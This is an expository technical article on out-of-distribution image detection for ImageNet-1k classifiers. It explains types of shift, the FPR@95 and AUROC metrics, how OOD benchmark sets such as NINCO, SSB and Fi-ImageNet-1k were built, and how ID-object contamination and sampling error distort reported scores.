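# Out-of-distribution image benchmarks and shift detection with pretrained embeddings

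## What counts as a shift, and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning model was not designed to handle. Image classifiers face this problem because they pick from a fixed list of classes, which usually has no entry for "none of these". Most research takes the known classes from ImageNet-1k, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows an object from one of those classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

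*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested a vision transformer (ViT), a common type of neural network for images, on 100 photographs of the redbreast sunfish. The network sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, which do not include this fish. The first test counted a picture as familiar if the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top class, reached a cut-off set so that 95% of genuine ImageNet pictures passed. This test also passed 76 of the sunfish photographs. A different score from the same network, based on the distance between a picture's internal representation and those of the known classes, let only 2 through. A picture can pass the confidence test without the network being nearly certain, since the cut-off for a ViT in one of the paper's illustrations was 38%.

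A wrong label does the most harm when nothing marks it as doubtful. When a detector rejects an image, the system can refer the image to a person, move to a safe state or decline to answer, but an error the detector misses passes to whatever relies on the label. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", whereas one would expect well-designed software to issue a warning.

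### Semantic, covariate and prevalence shift

The joint distribution of an image X and its label Y factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). Definitions of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

Under semantic shift, new kinds of object appear, such as the sunfish, so P_test(Y=y) > 0 for some class y with P_train(Y=y) = 0. The classifier then has "no hope of reaching a correct label" (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025), because the correct label is not on its list. Some papers, including *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), write the condition only as P_test(Y) ≠ P_train(Y). That is too loose, because it also holds when only the frequencies of the old classes change. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a benchmark suite for OOD detectors,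 offers a stricter condition, under which a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability lies in a region where the ID distribution has practically none. Photographs of cars meet that condition for a classifier of animals.

Covariate shift changes the look or source of the images but not the relation between image and label, so P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X) while P_test(Y|X) = P_train(Y|X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In hospitals, the usual causes are new scanners and imaging protocols, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Many authors use "OOD generalization" to mean correct classification of covariate-shifted images, but OOD detection counts these images as in-distribution (ID) because they still belong to classes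 the classifier has, as a blurry photo of a dog does.

Prevalence shift, also known as label shift or target shift, changes the class proportions but not how each class looks, so P_test(Y) ≠ P_train(Y) while P_test(X|Y) = P_train(X|Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, but in January it predicts pneumonia in 5%. More patients have pneumonia in winter, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

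P(Y|X) generally cannot stay fixed in such a case. Suppose a certain shadow is 100 times as common on the films of pneumonia patients as on those of other patients. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. At a prevalence of 5%, it raises them from 1:19 to 100:19, a probability of about 84%.

The formula for prevalence shift sometimes appears in print the wrong way round. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) write that prevalence shift preserves P(Y|X), which is the condition for covariate shift. This looks like a slip, and their method does not depend on it. They resample the reference images to match the new class proportions, which makes sense only if P(X|Y) stays fixed. Papers also differ on whether a change of scanner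 is covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) treats it as a separate category, "acquisition shift", whereas Roschewitz and colleagues count it as a form of covariate shift. The broader usage is more convenient for image benchmarks because it covers changes in blur, style and camera.

### One image or a batch

A single-image detector computes a score for one image, compares the score with a threshold, and labels the image "ID" or "OOD".

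A batch shift detector compares a reference group of images, which represents the data the developers used to validate their model, with a group from current use. A statistical test computes the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same distribution. The detector reports a shift when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, commonly 5%. This result applies to the current group as a whole and does not identify which images caused it.

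Single-image detectors and tests on a whole group can each miss what the other catches. In the pneumonia example, every film may look ordinary on its own, even though a week's worth of films differs plainly from the reference group. One sunfish among a thousand ordinary photographs will barely change the result of a group test. An unusual image can also occur without any shift, because it may come from a thinly populated part of the training distribution, which is why *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* separates OOD detection from anomaly detection.

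The two tasks also differ in which shifts should raise an alarm. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers into one detector, states the usual position for single images, which is that a detector should flag semantic shift and pass covariate-shifted inputs as ID. Zhang and colleagues test this in what they call full-spectrum detection, where corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes count as ID. But when a hospital monitors a diagnostic model, the batch detector should report a change of scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues also try to identify the type of shift, because the remedies differ. Recalibrating the model's outputs can often deal with a change in prevalence, but it may do damage if the real cause is a new scanner.

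### Near and far OOD

Researchers divide OOD images into near and far, roughly according to how much they resemble the known classes. The Galápagos fur seal is near because it resembles a sea lion, which is an ImageNet-1k class. The distance score that let through 2% of the sunfish photographs let through 98% of the fur seal photographs. Near images can still be distinguishable from the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a classifier with a fur seal class recognised the animal in 92% of the same fur seal photographs.

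Papers agree less on where to draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD data. Under the most common rule, data is near-OOD if its classes are similar in meaning to the in-distribution classes, and far-OOD if they are very different. *COOkeD* instead defines near-OOD data as having only semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having covariate shift. Under that definition, a detector could do well on far-OOD images by responding to their style rather than to the new objects in them.

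Zhang and colleagues use two rules in the same benchmark to sort test sets into near and far. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they sort by content, so that photographs of other objects are near and handwritten digits or textures are far. They judge that ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes make such a division ambiguous, so for ImageNet they group the test sets by how poorly existing detectors have performed on them. This choice is practical, but it partly builds in the gap between near and far results on ImageNet, so that gap cannot serve as independent evidence that similarity of meaning makes detection hard.

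### Encoders and embeddings

An image classifier typically has two parts, an encoder and a final linear layer. The encoder, h, turns an image x into a vector h(x), called the embedding, which often contains several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The linear layer turns the embedding into one score per class, Wᵀh(x) + b, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities. In the sunfish case, the confidence score came from the probabilities and the distance score came from the embedding.

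Developers usually train the encoder on a large collection of images first, a stage called pretraining. In self-supervised pretraining, the images have no human labels, so the training task comes from the images themselves. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a family of such encoders at Meta, in part by giving two networks, a "student" and a "teacher", different crops of the same image and adjusting the student so that its output matched the teacher's. They intended the embeddings to be used without further training of the encoder for each new task.

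OpenAI's CLIP learned from text as well as images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to match images with their texts. Because the text supplies outside information about the image, CLIP is not strictly self-supervised, and Oquab and colleagues class models of this kind as weakly supervised.

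A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained weights unchanged. Training a single linear layer on top of it produces a classifier. This layer is called a linear probe and has the same form as the last layer described above. The probe's accuracy also indicates how much class information the embedding holds in an easily usable form.

General-purpose encoders have an advantage specific to shift detection. Roschewitz and colleagues argue that the encoder inside a pneumonia classifier mostly captures features that matter for pneumonia, whereas one trained without labels keeps a fuller summary of the image. That summary may include traces of the scanner, which can help detect a shift but should not affect a diagnosis.

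### FPR@95 and AUROC

Ten invented scores can show how the two usual measures for single-image detectors work. A higher score means the detector rates the image as more likely to be ID.

| Pictures | Scores |
|---|---|
| Six ID | 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.42 |
| Four OOD | 0.78, 0.55, 0.31, 0.12 |

FPR@95 is the share of OOD pictures the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of ID pictures. A lower value is better. With only six ID pictures, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.42. Two of the four OOD pictures score above it, so FPR@95 is 50%.

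AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID picture scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD picture, with ties counting half. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs here. The OOD picture at 0.78 scores below four of the ID pictures, the one at 0.55 scores below five, and the remaining two score below all six. So 21 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 50% for a detector that guesses.

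A single low-scoring ID picture can change FPR@95 much more than AUROC. If the ID picture at 0.42 had scored 0.60, the threshold would rise with it, and FPR@95 would fall from 50% to 25%, while AUROC would rise only from 87.5% to about 92%. Real test sets are far larger, but FPR@95 still depends on the few ID pictures with the lowest scores, and one detector can beat another on FPR@95 but lose to it on AUROC.

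Papers also differ on which class counts as "positive". Bitterwolf and colleagues treat ID pictures as the positives, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues state the reverse convention, under which FPR@95 is the share of ID pictures that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the toy set, the detector has to catch all four OOD pictures to reach 95%. It then also flags the ID pictures at 0.74 and 0.42, so FPR@95 becomes 33%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

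A batch detector gives one result per group, so neither number describes it. The relevant measures are how often it raises a false alarm on unshifted groups and how often it detects a real shift. Estimating either rate requires many repetitions. Roschewitz and colleagues drew 200 fresh samples for each set-up to measure how often their method identified the right type of shift.

### Two problems that share the name contamination

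ID contamination occurs when a test image labelled OOD shows an object from an ID class. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a picture of a flying fox, a bat with no ImageNet-1k class, with oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet-1k class. A ViT recognised the fruit and accepted the picture as ID, which the evaluation counted as an error. In the toy example, if the OOD picture scoring 0.78 turned out to contain an object from an ID class, removing it would lower FPR@95 from 50% to 33% and raise AUROC to about 94%, with no change to the detector.

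Pretraining overlap means that the encoder's pretraining data contained the test images, near-copies of them, or other images of the same kind. Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images from the web images they collected, but this does not remove other photographs of the same kind of object. Overlap may inflate a detector's score, because the "unknown" objects are missing from the list of classes but not from the encoder's pretraining data.

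Anyone willing to look through the test images can find ID contamination, and it affects every detector evaluated on them. Pretraining overlap is specific to a test set and an encoder, and checking for it directly requires access to the pretraining data. A test set with no ID contamination can still overlap heavily with an encoder's pretraining data. The sunfish photographs contain no ImageNet-1k object, but the ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection whose roughly 21,800 classes include "sunfish". It is unclear whether this overlap explains why the ViT's distance score worked so well, because Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried a ConvNeXt, a different architecture pretrained on the same dataset, and the same distance score accepted 81 of the 100 fish as in-distribution.

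## How out-of-distribution image sets are assembled

OOD images for ImageNet-1k are hard to collect in bulk because its classes, which include animals, tools, food and scenery, cover much of what people photograph.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a tree, from general terms such as "animal" to specific ones such as "elephant". Its images came from web searches for the words in each group, and people checked that they fitted the group's definition. ImageNet-1k is a selection from the full collection, ImageNet-21k. Some OOD sets use images from the thousands of classes left over, which were collected the same way. Others use collections unrelated to ImageNet.

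### Sets for semantic shift

The easiest method is to reuse an entire existing dataset. Textures holds 5,640 pictures for research on texture recognition, sorted by 47 patterns such as "striped" and "bubbly". *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021), a paper on detection with large numbers of classes, used all of it as OOD data for ImageNet-1k. But Textures labels only the pattern in each picture, so some pictures show objects that belong to ImageNet-1k classes. For example, bubbly pictures often show bubbles, and "bubble" is an ImageNet-1k class. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore removed four patterns (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled), which left 5,160 pictures. It kept the striped pictures, although many of them show zebras, and "zebra" is also an ImageNet-1k class.

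Wang and colleagues also object to sets with a single theme, because a detector that happens to suit the theme will look better than it is. As evidence, they cite the gap between the best and the average AUROC of nine detectors on the same classifier, which was 10.5 points on Textures and 5.6 points on their own, more varied set. This gap is at best a rough guide to the effect of a theme, because it was largest, at 14.4 points, on ImageNet-O, which covers many subjects but whose makers chose its pictures to defeat one kind of detector.

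Huang and Li built other sets from classes they chose by name. iNaturalist contains 859,000 pictures of more than 5,000 species. They selected 110 plant species absent from ImageNet-1k and drew 10,000 pictures of them at random. They also took 10,000 pictures from 50 categories of Places, a collection of scenes. Choosing by name is less reliable for scenes than for species, whose names identify the main object in the picture, because a scene's name gives little information about the objects in it. "Hayfield" is not an ImageNet-1k class, but "hay" is, and underwater scenes often show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are also ImageNet-1k classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found ID objects in more than half of the Places pictures they sampled and in very few of the plant pictures.

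Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, replaced judgement about names with a distance. They wanted new kinds of object without a change in the type of photograph, so they took their candidates from a version of ImageNet-21k with about 11,000 classes. For each candidate class c outside ImageNet-1k they added up the path lengths d in the WordNet tree to all 1,000 ID classes:

D(c) = d(c, 1) + d(c, 2) + … + d(c, 1000)

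They then sorted the candidates by the distance D and chose 1,000 relatively close classes for a "Hard" split and 1,000 distant ones for an "Easy" split, each with 50,000 images. These splits form the ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). The distance tracks difficulty to some extent. Two detectors scored 5 to 6 points lower in AUROC on Hard than on Easy, whereas raising the number of randomly chosen OOD classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

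D sums a class's distances to all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, so a class one step away from a single ID class can still have a large D if the other 999 are far off. A class can also have a distance above zero without being OOD. For example, SSB includes "rainbow lorikeet", although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet-1k class and every rainbow lorikeet is a lorikeet.

Three smaller parts of SSB, on birds, cars and aircraft, do not use WordNet. For the birds, Vaze and colleagues used 312 labelled features, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and placed an unknown species in a harder group the more features it shared with a known one. Classifiers for images like these commonly start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but ImageNet contains some of the same classes, so Vaze and colleagues pretrained on Places without labels instead.

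In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a classifier to select pictures for ImageNet-O. They removed the ImageNet-1k classes from the full ImageNet collection and ran the remaining pictures through a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They kept the pictures that it assigned to an ImageNet-1k class with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. The intended in-distribution set is a subset of 200 ImageNet-1k classes. Graduate students memorised the classes so that they could spot pictures showing more than one of them.

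The filter selects pictures by the network's top probability, which puts detectors that use the same number at a disadvantage. The pictures also misled classifiers that weren't used to choose them, so the difficulty is not specific to one network. A more serious problem is that the filter tends to keep labelling mistakes. If a picture from a leftover class shows an ID object, a good classifier should give it a high top probability, so it passes the filter more easily than a true outlier would. For instance, ImageNet-O contains pictures of "pastry dough", and "dough" is an ImageNet-1k class. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise against testing models trained on the full ImageNet collection, a case of pretraining overlap in which they say the set becomes trivial.

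To build OpenImage-O, Wang and colleagues had people judge every picture in the test set of OpenImages, which contains 125,436 Flickr photographs gathered without a list of classes or tags. For each photograph, a classifier selected the ten most likely ImageNet-1k classes, and labellers saw each class name beside the most similar ImageNet picture from that class. They marked the photograph as belonging to one of the ten classes, belonging to none of them, or "difficult". At least two people labelled each photograph independently, and it was included only if they agreed it was OOD. This left 17,632 photographs, about 14% of the original set.

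This procedure gives a broad mix of subjects, but its reliability depends on the list of ten classes. If the background contains a small ID object whose class is not on the list, the labeller has no prompt to look for it.

### Sets for covariate shift

The simplest way to make a covariate-shift set is to corrupt existing images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, as *RobustART* (2021) describes. They fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and each comes in five strengths. The original labels still apply, and researchers can vary the strength of a corruption while keeping the scene the same. But software generates all the corruptions, and real snow changes a scene more than added white flecks do.

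ImageNet-R collects artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet-1k classes, and ImageNet-Sketch collects sketches. Both differ greatly in style from ImageNet's photographs, but colour, texture and background all change together, so a drop in performance can't be traced to any one of them. ObjectNet separates some of these factors. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its pictures come from crowd workers, with controls on the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. Staging every photograph takes effort and favours objects that people can pick up and turn.

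ImageNetV2 is an attempt to repeat the collection of ImageNet's test pictures as closely as possible, with no deliberate change. Hendrycks and colleagues report that matching the original's difficulty seemed to require selecting the pictures that crowd workers found easiest and most obvious. They also cite an estimate that moving from the old test set to the new one lowers accuracy by less than 3.6%. The remaining shift comes from details of the selection, so ImageNetV2 is a realistic but mild test.

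Hendrycks and colleagues also built a much harder set of in-distribution pictures, ImageNet-A, by the same kind of filtering as ImageNet-O. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist. They removed any picture that either of two ResNet-50s classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%, which left 8,925. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, such as one particular class mistaken for another, which left 1,452, and chose 80 of these by hand. The finished set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

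### How OpenOOD v1.5 groups the sets

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these sets into a single benchmark for ImageNet-1k.

| Group | Test sets | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ID | 45,000 ImageNet-1k validation images | ID |
| Near-OOD | SSB Hard (980 classes, 49,000 images), NINCO | OOD |
| Far-OOD | iNaturalist plants, Textures, OpenImage-O | OOD |
| Added for full-spectrum detection | ImageNet-C (a sample of 10,000), ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 | ID |

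The standard and full-spectrum versions use the same OOD sets, so any difference between their results comes from the extra ID images. Zhang and colleagues reserve the other 5,000 validation images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for tuning a detector's settings. The OOD tuning images therefore come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, which may slightly favour detectors with many settings to tune.

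The near-OOD result is the average of the AUROCs on SSB Hard and NINCO, so the two sets count equally even though SSB Hard is more than eight times the size of NINCO. Equal weighting helps here because every NINCO image was checked, while SSB Hard images were chosen by class. But SSB Hard still contributes half the score, so any ID objects in its images can affect the result.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") after finding objects from ImageNet classes in existing out-of-distribution sets. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

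Each class started as a base class, meaning all the pictures under one name in an existing or newly downloaded collection. Of the 64 base classes, 35 come from Species, a dataset of iNaturalist pictures. Seven come from a food dataset, four from a general object dataset, four from a dataset of objects in nursing homes, three from Places and one from ImageNet-21k. The remaining ten were downloaded from iNaturalist and other websites such as Flickr. The classes were chosen for variety and difficulty rather than at random, since nobody has a list of everything a classifier might be given.

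Next they used WordNet's definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia to check whether the base class was outside ImageNet-1k. An ImageNet-1k class often has several names, and pictures in the class may fit only one of them, so they required an OOD picture to fit none. The class for orangutans, for example, also carries the name *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan still cannot serve as an outlier because it fits the name "orangutan". The northern elephant seal does not fall under "sea lion" because it lacks the external ears that sea lions have.

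The authors then inspected every picture themselves instead of hiring labellers. To help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, they displayed the five that a vision transformer rated most likely beside each picture. They removed a picture if any part of an ID object was visible or if they could not tell. They also removed pictures in which the OOD object was missing. iNaturalist users often photograph tracks or remains, for example, and a footprint is a poor test of whether a detector recognises an unfamiliar animal.

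Bitterwolf and colleagues largely trusted the species labels in iNaturalist because experts curate them. The method also depends on the attention of a few inspectors, although they could look for any of the 1,000 classes and the five suggestions were only a reminder. Because the out-of-distribution classes are a hand-picked mixture, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend computing FPR@95 separately for each one and reporting the spread as well as the mean.

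NINCO includes 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 artificial images, such as plain black or plain white pictures. A camera fault could produce images like these, and any reasonable detector should reject them. The NINCO paper suggests counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. It reports these results separately from the main score, so that an average over natural photographs cannot hide a complete failure on black images.

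### ImageNet-OOD

NINCO takes most of its images from outside ImageNet. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to get equally clean outliers from ImageNet-21k, so that, apart from the objects, the images would differ as little as possible from those in ImageNet-1k.

They removed the ID classes and every class above or below one in the WordNet tree. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, an ImageNet-1k class. They also removed everything below "organism", because WordNet mixes biological categories with everyday ones. Pictures labeled "herbivore" show cattle, but the tree does not connect the two terms. Another rule covered ID classes that a classifier might learn in a more general form. A classifier that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat should count as new.

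Some classes could not be judged by their definitions alone. A viola looks almost exactly like a violin unless the two are side by side, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one. The team spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by eye and another six hours removing pictures with wrong labels, which left 31,807 images. The set is large and close in style to ImageNet-1k, but it excludes everything under "organism", so it cannot test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar animal or plant. NINCO is the strongest set for that test because most of its classes come from a species dataset.

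### Fi-ImageNet-1k

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for outliers inside ImageNet-1k itself. Some of its validation images are mislabelled, and a few of those show an object that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images with the help of human experts and language models. It left 2,597 without a class, marking 474 "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 "uncertain", and did not record what these images showed.

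Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their annotators five sources of evidence on each picture:

- a description by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which could name either an ImageNet-1k class or something else
- the results of reverse image searches, which sometimes led to the original page and a precise name
- the original ImageNet-1k label
- the ImageNet-1k classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the picture
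- the classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved pictures with the same original label

The model's ranking depends on the particular picture and the list of frequent corrections depends on the label, so they cover different kinds of mistake. One picture originally labeled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. Before accepting it as OOD, the annotators had to compare it with the classes from both lists.

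Two annotators who knew all 1,000 classes first labeled every picture independently. Each annotator labeled a picture "OOD" if it showed no ID object and they could propose a name for the object it did show, and "ID" if it contained an ImageNet-1k object. They used "ambiguous" for objects they could not identify from the evidence and for damaged or empty pictures. The team accepted the labels on which both annotators agreed. A third annotator then joined them to review the disagreements, and any picture on which the three could not all agree became ambiguous.

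| ReImageNet's mark | Pictures | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet-1k class" | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "Uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The first row shows how hard these judgements are. ReImageNet's annotators had placed 474 pictures outside the 1,000 classes, but the new team found an ID object in 197 (42%) of them. These pictures are among the most confusing in ImageNet, so the rate does not carry over to sets such as NINCO. It suggests, however, that a single human judgement is weak evidence in borderline cases.

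The 655 outliers cover 522 kinds of object. The annotators marked 358 of them as closely related to the original label, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument. For the ID side of the test, the team removed the 655 outliers and the 980 ambiguous pictures from the 50,000 validation images and used the remaining 48,365.

These outliers are difficult because someone had already mistaken each one for a member of an ImageNet-1k class. Results on the set therefore show how well detectors handle near misses, but give little evidence of how they would handle the mix of unfamiliar objects that a classifier encounters in use. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes. If some of the training images labelled "electric ray" show other fish, a classifier has learned to accept other fish as electric rays, and the test then penalises the detector for an error in the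 training labels.

### Photographic style and the supply of outliers

When outliers come from another collection, a detector may identify them by their appearance rather than their content. Zhang and colleagues left two older sets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because visible artefacts in the images made detection trivial. Hendrycks and colleagues note that local image statistics alone are enough to identify some of the images previously used as outliers.

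Yang and colleagues argue that even sets of carefully chosen photographs, such as NINCO and OpenImage-O, may contain hidden covariate shifts, because their makers did not follow ImageNet's collection procedure. In support, they grouped pictures from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k picture, as measured by a separate self-supervised encoder. At similar distances, several recent detectors reacted more strongly to the changes of style in ImageNet-R than to the new objects in ImageNet-OOD. In another example, zooming in on a picture of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but made two detectors score the picture as much less familiar.

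This shows that detectors can respond to style, but not how much style affects a score on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best detector for one strong classifier accepted their outliers at 3.8 times the rate it accepted NINCO's. Their pictures share ImageNet's style, but they had also misled people, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to style.

Outliers from the same source as the ID data avoid most of the style problem, but usable ones are scarce. The leftover classes of ImageNet-21k provide many images, but these either include some ID content or, after the strict cleaning by Yang and colleagues, exclude all living things. They are also a poor test for any network pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Errors in the validation set provide far fewer outliers. The 655 in Fi-ImageNet-1k make up 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images, and nobody can collect more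 from that set.

### How precise a score on 655 images can be

FPR@95 on an OOD set is a proportion, so its sampling error follows from a standard formula. Rozumnyi and colleagues set Zᵢ = 1 if the detector wrongly accepts picture i and Zᵢ = 0 if it does not. The measured rate is the average of these values over n pictures,

p̂ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ) / n

If the pictures are independent draws and p is the true rate, the average of p̂ over repeated samples is p, whatever the value of n. A small set gives a noisier result but does not push it up or down. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n. Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, the standard error has an upper limit:

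SE(p̂) = √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ 1/(2√n)

For n = 655, the standard error is at most 1/(2√655), or 1.95 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points in either direction. For NINCO's 5,879 pictures, the standard error is at most 0.65 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the calculation by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 pictures from each of the other test sets. The average over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the result on the full set, and the standard deviation was between 1.39 and 1.80 points.

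An error of this size hardly matters when comparing Fi-ImageNet-1k with the hardest of the older sets, because Fi-ImageNet-1k is 17 points harder. It matters more when ranking detectors. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the best detector on Fi-ImageNet-1k leads the next by 2.1 points. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference could be as large as 2.8 points. Both detectors were tested on the same images, which usually makes the error smaller, but a 2.1-point lead is still weak evidence that one is better.

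The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, which is closer to true for some sets than for others. NINCO has about 92 pictures per class on average, and detectors tend to succeed or fail on whole classes. The vision transformer's distance score, for example, accepted nearly all the fur seal pictures but did well on the long-tailed silverfish, an insect. A claim about unfamiliar kinds of object in general therefore depends more on the number of kinds than on the number of pictures. If NINCO's 64 classes were a random draw from all such kinds, the standard error of the mean rate per class could reach 1/(2√64), or 6.25 points. For the 522 kinds in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the same limit is about 2.2 points, although that set has only a ninth as many pictures. Neither set is a random draw, so these figures leave out any bias from how its makers chose the classes.

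## What image-by-image inspection found in the test sets

A standard error measures sampling variation but not the error from mislabelled images, so enlarging an OOD set does not correct for any images in it that show ImageNet-1k objects. To measure how common such images were, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each widely used set and checked each one by eye. They excluded images they could not decide on, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

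| OOD set | Share showing an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points in either direction. Sampling error could therefore reverse the order of Places and Species, but it could not explain the gap between those two and the plants.

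The Easy split of SSB had a higher share (53.4%) than the Hard split, although its makers chose its classes for their distance from ImageNet-1k in the WordNet tree. This is probably because the distance between two class names is only weakly related to what else appears in the photographs.

### Categorical and incidental contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues call contamination categorical when the OOD class itself belongs to an ID class. For example, Places has a class "cornfield", and "corn" is an ImageNet-1k class. The largest group in Species, fungi, mostly coincides with the ImageNet-1k class "mushroom". Reading the class list carefully can catch many of these cases, including some that the WordNet tree misses, such as "police dog", whose pictures mostly show German shepherds, an ImageNet-1k class.

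Contamination is incidental when the class is new but a picture also contains an ID object. A photograph labelled "sky" may include a plane, and one labelled "table knife" may include a plate. Finding these cases requires looking at the pictures themselves.

Dropping whole classes therefore removes only some of the contamination. Even in the version of Textures without the four overlapping patterns, 20.0% of the pictures showed ID objects. Checking individual pictures, as was done for OpenImage-O, works better but also misses some. At a rate of 4.9%, about 860 pictures in that set would be contaminated.

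### Why a better classifier can get a worse score

One of the audited photographs shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet-1k class. A ViT recognised the pole with confidence above the cut-off, so the evaluation recorded a false acceptance. A ResNet-50, the weaker classifier, had low confidence in every class, so its result counted as a correct rejection. The ViT also accepted the photograph of the flying fox in front of oranges. The ResNet-50 misclassified that one as "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was below the cut-off, so this also counted as a correct rejection.

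Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the ViT's FPR@95 on the original samples with its FPR@95 on the pictures that passed inspection. They used the confidence score and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average. The last column below, which is not in their paper, is a calculated estimate of how often the ViT accepted the contaminated pictures. It is approximate because the original samples also include the undecided pictures.

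| Set and score | FPR@95, original | FPR@95, cleaned | Contaminated pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, confidence | 59.5% | 39.9% | about 73% |
| Places, distance | 58.3% | 32.0% | about 76% |
| Species, confidence | 66.2% | 40.7% | about 85% |
| Species, distance | 49.5% | 16.3% | about 75% |

Cleaning lowered every rate and widened the gap between the two scores. On Places, the distance score led by 1.2 points before cleaning and 7.9 points after. The cleaned Places sample has only about 150 pictures, so the wider lead amounts to about a dozen pictures. The evidence from Species is stronger, since the lead there grew from 16.7 to 24.4 points. More than 85% of the distance score's apparent mistakes on Species were pictures that contained an ID object.

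### The arithmetic of contamination

Let p be the contaminated share of a test set, r the detector's true false positive rate on clean outliers, and q the rate at which it accepts contaminated pictures. Then

measured FPR = (1 − p)r + pq

ImageNet-O has p = 0.202. Suppose a detector has a true rate of r = 0.10 and accepts contaminated pictures as often as ordinary ID pictures, so q = 0.95. The measured rate is then 0.798 × 0.10 + 0.202 × 0.95 = 27.2%, which is 2.7 times the true rate. With the same q, even a detector that rejected every clean outlier would have a measured rate of 19.2%.

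Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second detector is worse on clean outliers (r = 0.15) but recognises fewer of the ID objects (q = 0.50). By the same formula, its measured rate is 22.1%, so it appears to beat the first detector by 5 points.

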